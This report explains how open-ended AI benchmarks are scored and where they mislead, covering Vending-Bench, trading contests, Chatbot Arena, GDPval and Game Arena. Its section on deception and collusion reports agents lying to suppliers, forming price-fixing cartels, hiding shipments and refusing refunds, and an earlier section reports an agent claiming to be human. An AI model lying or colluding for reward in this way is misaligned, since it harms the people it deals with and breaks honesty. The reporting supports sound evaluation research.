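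The best-known example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs. It tests whether a model can keep a simple business, a simulated vending machine, going over a very long run. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with 12 slots. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them orders, and checks its stock and cash. It delegates the physical work, such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash, to a second agent that stands in for a human worker.

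The model's input includes only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so the harness gives it three databases for notes. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward 5 minutes to 5 hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used around 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours.

A language model writes the suppliers' emails, using real data about each wholesaler. A formula determines what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal number of daily sales, and how strongly sales react to price. The formula then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise. The final score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale cost.

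Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and o3-mini $907. One person, who had never seen the task, played for five hours and reached $844. Each run had a limit on messages rather than days, so the runs covered different periods. The person gained about $5 a day over 67 days and o3-mini roughly $4 a day over a longer period, so o3-mini's higher total does not mean it ran the business better.

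Every model had runs that collapsed, usually because the agent assumed an order had arrived before it had. The agent then told the second agent to stock goods that were not there and misunderstood the resulting error. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it tried to report the charges to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between when a model's memory filled up and when it stopped selling, so full memory does not explain the collapses.

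### How one good run lifts an average

Gemini 1.5 Flash started each of its five runs of the original test with $500 and finished with a mean of $572, but its median result was a loss. Four of the runs failed within days without a sale and ended at or below $500. The worst ended at $476, so the one good run, which raised the mean above $500, ended at no more than about $955.

Suppose model A earns $10,000 in one run out of ten and $400 in the others, which averages $1,360 over many runs, while model B always earns $2,000. A ranking that relies on A's $10,000 run can put A first, even though B earns more on average.

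| Test | How often A ranks above B |
|---|---|
| Mean of 5 runs | 41 percent |
| Mean of 50 runs | 6 percent |
| Median of 5 runs | Under 1 percent |

One lucky run in five raises A's mean to $2,320, and a set of five runs includes at least one lucky run 41 percent of the time. The median nearly always gives the right order here. It would give the same order if A's lucky runs earned $100,000, though A would then be the better choice for anyone who could afford many runs. This is because the median describes a typical run, while the mean reflects what many runs earn together. More runs make both estimates more reliable, but they are expensive.

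### The current version

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each run lasts a simulated year and the score is the final bank balance, excluding unsold stock. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515 across five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The leaderboard lists unlabeled margins of $1,074 for Astra and $2,094 for Opus 5. If these are standard deviations between runs, Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four standard errors and almost certainly real. If they are standard errors, the lead is about 1.8 standard errors and could be luck. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are too close to rank in either case.

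More runs would settle this, but they are expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the cost of one simulated year as $810 for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, whose average score was $14,428. Fifty runs would therefore cost about $40,000 for Astra and $5,000 for Sol.

### The simulator's hidden maximum

A score based on an agent's bank balance has no fixed maximum, but the rules of the simulation limit how much the agent can earn. Suppose a drink sells ten a day at $2, and each 10-cent change in price moves daily sales by one in the opposite direction. If the agent buys the drink for $1, the best price is $2 and the profit is $10 a day. If a supplier gave the drinks away, the best price would be $1.50 and the profit $22.50 a day. No agent could earn more than that from this drink, and the vending machine has only 12 slots, which limits how many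 products it can sell at once.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's average. Epoch concludes that models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. This goes a little far, since the figure is an estimate and not a result that a person achieved. The estimate does suggest that scores can still rise a lot. The best scores have risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate they would take nearly five years to reach $63,000.

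Backlund and Petersson wrote that saturation has no precise definition when a score has no upper limit. They proposed treating the test as saturated once models consistently use the simulation's rules to reach a high net worth, with little variation between runs. A model could meet that definition by mastering the simulator without being good at running a real shop.

The factors that Andon Labs lists for the demand formula, such as price, season and weather, also leave out how the shop has treated its customers, which matters to real shops. Unless the simulator tracks this in some other way, an agent that refuses a refund keeps the money and loses no future sales.

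### Factories

*Factorio* is a video game in which players mine raw materials and build automated factories. In the *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), an agent plays by writing Python programs that inspect the map and place machines. In open play it has to build the largest factory it can, and the score is the value of what the factory produces. For a factory that makes 40 plastic bars a minute, the paper's example, the raw materials alone would score 224, and turning them into plastic raises the score to 352.

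The game has no natural end and no customers whose demand could run out, so an agent can keep raising its score by expanding or unlocking more advanced products until it reaches its budget or time limit. This puts the hidden maximum much further away than in Vending-Bench. The score is harder to interpret, though, because most people have some idea of what earning $15,000 a year from a vending machine means, but almost nobody knows what a production score of 352 means.

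### Trading contests

Trading contests replace the simulator with a real market, which no designer controls. In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the company behind a contest called Alpha Arena asks whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency, all with the same prompts, for just over a fortnight. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances from November 2025:

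| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

A seventh account that never traded would have come third.

Qwen's 22 percent gain is weak evidence of skill. Suppose that the returns of traders with no skill average zero over such a period, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, which is a smaller spread than these six showed. One such trader has a 13 percent chance of gaining 22 percent or more. If six of them trade independently, the chance that at least one does is 57 percent.

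Skill takes years to show in trading results. A good trader's average yearly gain might equal the standard deviation of its yearly results. Such a trader would be ahead after two weeks 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a trader with no skill, and its gains would take about four years to become statistically significant. The large losses in Alpha Arena are a little more informative, since an account rarely loses half its value in two weeks unless the trader takes big risks.

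Repeating the contest is harder than repeating a simulation because nobody can replay the market. Nof1 held another round that ended in December 2025, with four competitions over two weeks. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Grok 4.2 won with an average gain of 12 percent and made money in all four. GPT-5.1 came second, a month after GPT-5 had come last in the earlier contest. Four competitions are better evidence than one, but these all took place in the same two weeks of the same market, so one lucky bet on its direction could have paid off in all of them.

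### A real shop

Andon Labs also helped Anthropic test an agent in a real shop. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its tools, listed in Willison's *Project Vend*, included notes, web search and a way to talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service.

The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. In the simulation, by contrast, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had turned $500 into $2,218 on average.

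Much of this difference probably comes from the customers. The simulated customers are a formula, whereas Anthropic's employees asked for discounts, invented reasons why they deserved them and ordered a metal cube as a joke. These employees may also be unusually keen to trick an AI. The simulation also leaves out the law. A second phase with newer models and more tools made a profit, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customers could still manipulate the agent and that it still ran into legal problems. An AI-run kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

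In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. By December 2026 the site listed 15 businesses with 12 sales in total. All 15 had lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have scored higher than any of them. The smallest loss, $18, belonged to a business with no sales. Scores this low mostly reflect how much each agent spent.

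### When deception and collusion pay

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told in their prompt that only the final balance counts. Some models lie and fix prices, though they are not prompted to do either. Petersson compares the incentive to that for tax fraud, where people who get away with it keep more money (AI Engineer, 2026).

Lies to suppliers are the most direct example. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run it paid $1.35 for a soda and told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. In the drink example above, a supplier who matched a false quote of 79 cents would raise the best possible daily profit from $10 to about $12.20.

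Price-fixing appears in a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In other simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Agents also cheat one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

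The balances in this table come from runs without competitors, while the conduct comes from both versions.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
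| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This avoids counting memory errors as lies, but it may miss lies that meet neither condition.

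Astra's result shows that a model can earn the most without lying, though there is still some evidence that better conduct reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.8 scored lower than they did. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can mislead. Opus 5.5, for example, stopped colluding and also earned less than Opus 5 when it ran a machine alone. Its refusal to fix prices cannot explain that drop, because it had nobody to collude with.

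The balance therefore measures how much money a model makes by any means the simulator allows. A real company that fixed prices would risk prosecution, but in Vending-Bench 2 the only way to lose the business is to run out of money. The lies may also be weaker evidence of how models would behave in real companies than they seem, since a model that recognises a simulation might treat lying to a supplier as part of a game.

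Evaluators cannot simply subtract the money an agent made by lying from its score. If a lie gets the agent a cheaper supplier in March, that changes how much stock it can afford in April and every order after that. The only way to learn what an honest agent would have earned is to run the year again with one.

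## Rating models from pairwise votes

Much of what people ask of AI models, such as an explanation or a letter, has no single right answer and no price to score it by. People find it hard to mark such work consistently but easier to choose between two versions, and evaluators can turn many such choices into a rating for each model. The ratings have no maximum, because a new model can always beat the current leader.

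The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it would be hard for so many different voters to apply the same marking scheme.

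### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, to all the votes together. It is the logistic curve from the first section with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and the fit picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Multiplying each strength by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) puts it on the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use. If A's rating is d points higher than B's, then

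P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the votes, 200 points means 76 percent, and 400 points means 91 percent. As on the earlier curve, only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 500 to every rating would not change these percentages. A rating of 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with the ratings of other models in the same pool.

The fit also ranks models that were never compared directly. If A beats B in 64 percent of votes and B beats C in 64 percent, A is 200 points above C and should beat it in 76 percent of votes. This works only if strength is a single quantity. If A writes better and C programs better, the result depends on what voters ask.

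Chatbot Arena first used the Elo system, which updates ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a fixed version of a model doesn't change. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. Neither method can measure without limit, since a model that won every vote would have no finite best estimate under Bradley–Terry, just like a model that answers every item on a test correctly.

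### How many votes a small gap needs

A model with a 20-point lead should win about 52.9 percent of the votes, which is 2.9 percentage points above half. The standard error of a share near one half is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of votes. For the 2.9-point margin to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95 percent level, the two models need about 1,160 head-to-head votes, not counting ties. With that many votes, a real 20-point lead would still pass the test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the observed share as to raise it. Detecting the lead four times out of five takes about 2,400 votes.

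| Rating gap | Expected share of votes | Votes needed to reach the 95 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 49 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 190 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,600 |

Halving the rating gap between two models roughly quadruples the votes needed to tell them apart. According to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a company blog, the text leaderboard had 5,781,909 votes on 339 models on 11 April 2026. Each vote compares two models, so that is about 34,000 votes per model. But 339 models form about 57,000 pairs, so if votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 100. Most of the ranking therefore relies on indirect comparisons through shared opponents.

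New models have far fewer votes than established ones. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. With 1,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, the 95 percent margin of error is about 22 points either way, so a model's exact rank is unreliable when it is first listed.

### Corrections to the raw votes

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and bullet points. Arena includes terms for length and formatting in the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate how much these features raise a model's rating, then removes that effect. If two models are otherwise equal and the one with longer answers wins 54 percent of the votes, length raises its rating by 28 points, which the correction removes.

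This correction can remove too much or too little. Some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needed, and the correction takes away part of the credit for that. It also misses appealing traits that nobody has measured, such as flattery. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary fit in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

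The changelog lists many other changes to the method:

- In July 2025 Arena strengthened two filters. One limits repeated prompts and removes around 10 percent of votes. The other discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4 percent.
- The same month it gave more weight to votes on models that appear rarely. This widened the margins and produced more ties in the ranking.
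- In September 2025 it began removing voters with statistically anomalous patterns.
- Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons. In these, voters favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias.

The newer votes also involve longer and harder prompts. Each such change slightly alters what a rating measures, which affects comparisons between years.

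### Publishing the best of many variants

The most serious criticism of Chatbot Arena comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants of a model under false names, then published a score only for the one they released. It counted 27 such variants from Meta between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

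Publishing only the best of many variants' scores raises the published score even if every variant is equally good. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, so some variants will score above their true rating by luck, and picking the highest score favors them. This table shows how much the score is expected to rise when the variants are identical.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
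|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted the same model twice without telling the operators, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with the two entries being equally strong. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can hide the lower score benefits even when the difference is due to chance, as it was here.

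The main disagreement was over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues described the result of their simulation as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. It also argued that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant starts with 1,000 votes and a rating 22 points too high by luck, 9,000 new votes reduce the excess to about 2 points.

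Fresh votes do not remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences between variants. Some variants please voters more than others without being better at anything else, and choosing the most pleasing one raises the rating permanently. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the platform helps companies find their best models. That holds if what pleases voters is what users need. Llama 4 is a cautionary example. Meta entered a version that the operators described, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta released a different version for download, which the operators then added separately. According to the data vendor Surge AI, the customised version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

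### Unequal access to votes

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the platform's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together had received about 30 percent. A company sees the prompts its models answer, and 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

To measure how much Arena data helps, they trained three versions of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, these versions beat a reference model in 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the two versions with Arena data did slightly worse than the one without. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge, rather than people, had compared the ArenaHard answers, so the gain might not carry over to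 real votes. In October 2026 Arena reported that training on 5 million of its votes had lifted an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on its live image leaderboard, which suggests that voting data can help a great deal.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its main product. One disagreement was largely about definitions. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9 percent of the platform, not 8.8 percent. Singh and colleagues' 8.9 percent covered only fully open-source models, and adding their figure for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6 percent.

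Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes its rules as of October 2026. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. A company that wants a launch-day score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that the platform had stopped showing without notice. This affected the ratings as well as fairness, because a retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked while it was available.

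Arena did not adopt their two main proposals, which were to publish every score and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three. Companies can still test several variants, and only they see the results of those they don't release. The preliminary mark deals with lucky scores but not with selection for voters' taste, and outsiders still can't tell how many variants a company tested to get a high rating.

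### Rating professional work

Arena's visitors mostly ask questions that fit in a chat window. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, instead draws its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who have 14 years of experience on average. A model produces the kind of document or other file that the job requires, and the evaluation compares it with a human expert's version. The researchers found that the best models were approaching the experts in quality, and released 220 of the tasks.

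GDPval always compares models with human experts, so its score is a win rate that cannot exceed 100 percent. Suppose one model beats the experts 95 percent of the time and another 97 percent. On the Elo scale, they are about 512 and 604 points above the experts, a difference of 92, so the better model should beat the other in 63 percent of direct comparisons. Telling the two apart would take about 735 comparisons with the experts for each model, but fewer than 60 direct comparisons between the two models.

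Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, computes Elo ratings for its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from blind pairwise comparisons of models' work. The models do GDPval's tasks with a command line and a web browser. A stronger model can always get a higher rating, even after every model beats the human experts. The ratings' precision still depends on the number of tasks. With one attempt at each of the 220 tasks, a direct comparison between two models can establish a gap of about 46 points or more, though comparisons with other models add some information.

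The scale needs a reference point. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the previous version used the work of human professionals. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the current version uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its rating frozen at 1600. A model rated 1800 should therefore beat DeepSeek's model about 76 percent of the time. Either reference fixes the scale, but comparing a model with professionals requires professional work in the same pool.

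Artificial Analysis combines both kinds of score in another test of office work, AA-Briefcase. A checklist records whether the model followed the instructions and reached the right conclusions, while pairwise comparisons cover the quality of the analysis and presentation. The checklist score can saturate, since a model can pass every check. But it protects against a polished report with a wrong conclusion, which a judge who only compares two reports might prefer.

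### AI models as judges

A panel of AI models makes the comparisons in GDPval-AA. The models are faster and cheaper than experts, who would have to read long files from 44 occupations, but AI judges tend to favour their own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models preferred their own responses 70 percent more often than humans preferred them.

An AI judge that prefers its own answers need not be biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that strong models may prefer their own answers because those answers are better, and that earlier studies could not determine whether this was so because they mostly used subjective tasks. Comparing AI judges with human voters helps only if the humans judge well. But even a small bias would matter. If a judge raised its own win rate from 50 to 55 percent, it would gain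 35 points, more than many gaps people argue about. Using a panel of judges from different companies reduces the effect but does not remove it.

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which rates new models from predicted votes instead of human ones. Arena trained a model on millions of human votes to predict which answer people would prefer. When a new model comes out, AutoEval generates its answers to real prompts from the site, predicts how people would vote and computes a rating in under an hour. Arena reports that the predictor matches human votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than leading language models do. For models released after the predictor's training data ended, AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, it chose the better one more than 90 percent of the time.

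AutoEval imitates voters, so it reproduces their mistakes and needs fresh votes as their tastes change. Its accuracy figures are good enough for a developer choosing which of many variants to test, but they measure only how well it predicts the leaderboard, not whether the leaderboard ranks models correctly.

### Whether voters can still tell strong models apart

The Elo scale has no maximum, but ratings can only separate models by differences that voters notice. Suppose model A would win 64 percent of votes against model B, a 100-point lead, if voters could always see the difference. If both models answer 70 percent of the questions so well that voters choose at random on those questions, A wins 54.2 percent of all votes, and its lead shrinks to 29 points. Establishing that A is better then takes about 540 votes instead of 49.

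Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether voters were getting worse at telling models apart. They used 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and compared only models that had not changed. Voters did not get worse in 2024. Among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share had an estimated trend of zero, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points a month. Over the same period voters rejected both answers increasingly often, which affects comparisons between years. Because the models date from 2024 or earlier, the study doesn't show whether the same voters could rank two models whose answers draw on far more knowledge than the voters have.

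Arena's description of AutoEval suggests that models are becoming harder to tell apart, because obvious failures are less common and the remaining differences are more subtle. One remedy is to count only the hardest prompts. Since November 2025, a separate leaderboard called Arena Expert has used the 5.5 percent of prompts that need the most expertise, and Arena reports that it separates models more sharply. But with 5.5 percent of the votes, the margins of error are about 4.3 times as wide, so the gaps between models would also have to be about 4.3 times as large for Arena Expert to rank them as well as the full leaderboard does.

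Harder questions also demand more of the voter, because checking facts is slow. Arena acknowledges that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is true. In July 2026 it added an optional ranking that combines votes with a factual check weighted at 25 percent. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that the weight is that low partly because the checks are pedantic and may not match what is most useful to people.

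Estimates of the voters' reliability differ. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them, about as often as two coin tosses differ. Surge sells human judgements, so it has an interest in that result. Chiang and colleagues had found good agreement between the site's voters and experts, but that was in early 2024, when models' mistakes were easier to spot. Collecting more votes cannot settle the question, because it reduces only random error. If most voters miss the same false claim, more votes will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

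Arena now relies less on votes to rate agents, because they work through many steps that a user may never read. Its Agent Arena, open since June 2026, also records events in the session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, tries again or corrects the model. These signals need as much care as votes do. Until September 2026, Arena measured how well agents respond to guidance by whether they fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and an agent that made none earned no credit.

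## Having models compete in games and set problems for one another

When models compete in a game, the rules decide who wins, so the result doesn't depend on what a voter notices and likes. Evaluators can also avoid voting by having models write problems for one another and checking the answers with a program. In both designs a model's score depends on its rivals, so there is no highest possible score. Supporters also argue that these tests get harder automatically as the rivals improve.

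### How a game tournament works

The largest example is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, launched in August 2025. It is unrelated to the voting site Arena. Game Arena's first three games are chess, poker and the party game Werewolf (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*).

The organisers choose a game with clear rules and then set up the harness, which determines what a model sees on its turn and what happens if it makes an illegal move. In Game Arena's chess matches, the model receives the position and all earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and replies with one move. If the move is illegal, the model is told only that, and it can try again up to three times. If all three retries are also illegal, it loses the game. The penalty in poker is milder, because the harness treats a second illegal action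 in a row as the most cautious legal one. A Game Arena chess rating therefore measures both how well a model plays and how well it keeps track of the board.

Every pair of models then plays many times, and each model plays White in half of its chess games. The models nearly always chose the Sicilian Defence as their opening, so the organisers added a version that starts from 20 popular openings, but this hardly changed the ranking.

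| Game | Players | Amount of play | Score | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | 40 games per pair | Elo rating, with the weakest model at 0 | Gemini 3 Pro 1,325, DeepSeek V3.2 0 |
| Poker | 2 | 20,000 hands per pair | Big blinds (the standard forced bet) won per 100 hands | GPT-5.2 +47, GPT-5 mini −95 |
| Werewolf | 8 | 31,472 games in total | Equilibrium rating | Gemini 3 Pro 0.10%, GPT-5 mini −6.78% |

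Playing the same number of games for every pair of models wastes money, because a few games are enough to show that a very strong model beats a very weak one. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of Game Arena with 39 models and ten games. Its scheduler fits ratings to the results so far and cuts the number of games for a pair once the ratings give more than 95 percent confidence about which model is better. Pairs rated within 40 points of each other played 96 percent of their maximum number of games, and pairs at least 500 points apart played 16 percent. This reduced the whole evaluation from 384,200 games to 147,015 and its cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Poker accounted for 73 percent of the spending, since each match lasts 100 hands.

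Playing fewer games does not seem to reduce accuracy much. The researchers ran the scheduler on the results of an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played all 40 games. Using 24 percent of those games, it put 98.9 percent of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. They could check this only for chess.

The harness had a large effect on the ratings. After the organisers updated it and retested eight models during 2026, those models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of 15 models they did not retest moved by at most 27 points as new models joined. In November, the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 63 points ahead of the next model.

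### Luck in poker

A poor player with good cards can win a hand of poker, and even a long match. Game Arena reduces the effect of luck by dealing every hand twice. If one model gets a pair of aces and its opponent gets a weak hand, the two later play the same deal with the seats and cards swapped. Both have then held the aces once, so a difference in their winnings comes mostly from how they played the cards.

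Swapping the cards does not remove all the luck, because the models may bet differently the second time and reach different situations. Each match has 100 hands, and both players' cards are shown after every hand so that the models can learn each other's habits, which makes the two versions of a match differ more. Plomecka and colleagues found that treating mirrored games as pairs made the margins of error in poker 10 percent narrower, about the same gain as playing 23 percent more hands.

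Most of the precision comes from the number of hands. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands over 180,000 hands, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 54. It played a ninth of those hands against each opponent, so the margin for a single pairing should be about three times as wide, or plus or minus 21 big blinds. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compare their test with an online contest called PokerBattle, in which each model played about 3,800 hands. With the same variation from hand to hand, the margin there would be about plus or minus 48 big blinds, slightly more than GPT-5.2's whole advantage.

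### Models that beat one another in a circle

The rating formula from the previous section gives each model one strength, so it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. This is not always true in games. Suppose A beats B in 80 percent of games, B beats C in 80 percent, and C beats A in 80 percent, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each model wins half of its games overall, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50 percent win rate in every pairing, which is wrong by 30 percentage points.

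The ratings also depend on who else takes part. Suppose B's developer enters a second, identical copy of B.

| Model | Average win rate among three models | Rating | Average win rate with the copy of B | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 60% | +53 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 40% | −53 |

A now leads because it usually beats two of its opponents. It is 106 points ahead of C, so the formula predicts that A will win 65 percent of their games, but A wins 20 percent.

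An equilibrium rating avoids this by scoring each model against a mix of opponents chosen so that no model can beat it on average. In the example, the mix is one third A, one third B and one third C. The copy of B does not affect the ratings, which stay equal, because the two versions of B share B's third. Equal ratings are a fairer summary than A's 53-point lead, though they still do not show which models beat which.

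No model can do better than break even against the equilibrium mix, so the best model's rating stays near zero however strong it is. If a much stronger model joined, it would take over the mix and the other models' ratings would fall. Large wins over weak models raise a model's Elo rating, but models outside the mix don't affect the others' equilibrium ratings.

### The equilibrium rating in Werewolf

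Game Arena uses an equilibrium rating for Werewolf mainly because the players have unequal roles. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose someone to eliminate each night. The other six are a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. Each night the seer can learn one player's role and the doctor can protect one player. By day everyone argues in plain language and votes to expel a suspect. When one model played all eight roles under the standard rules, the villagers' side won 73 percent of games. The organisers changed the rules until the villagers' side won 57 percent, but a model's win rate still partly reflects the roles it was assigned.

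The organisers therefore calculate each model's win rate in each role and use these rates in an imaginary game with three players. One player picks a role, and the other two each try to pick the model with the higher win rate in that role. The first player scores more when the gap between the two models is larger, so roles in which all models do about equally well have little effect on the ratings. The organisers then solve the game by finding probabilities for each combination of a role and two models such that no player gains by departing from them. A model's rating is the average difference between its win rate and a rival's, with the rival and role drawn from those probabilities.

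The method comes from *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), where the third player picks prompts instead of roles. As the paper explains, ratings from such equilibria can still be manipulated through redundant entries, so protection against copies is less complete than in the rock-paper-scissors example. Game Arena's version also compares win rates by role and ignores who played whom, so it could not detect three models that beat one another in a circle while playing the same role.

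The choice of method made little difference, because the equilibrium ratings put the eight models in the same order as Elo ratings did. The researchers also counted how often each model did better than each other one, to look for cycles (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A). They found none in the full set of 31,472 games, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average. Too few games can produce false cycles, so an apparent cycle needs the same statistical checks as a small gap between ratings.

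### One rating for ten games

A single rating can mislead even when no models beat one another in a cycle. Game Arena's overall rating weights ten games equally. In an earlier snapshot, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating (247 and 243), but their results against each other varied widely by game. Opus 5 won 54 games to Sol's 13, with one draw, across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action (another board game). Sol won all eight chess games and 118 of 200 poker matches.

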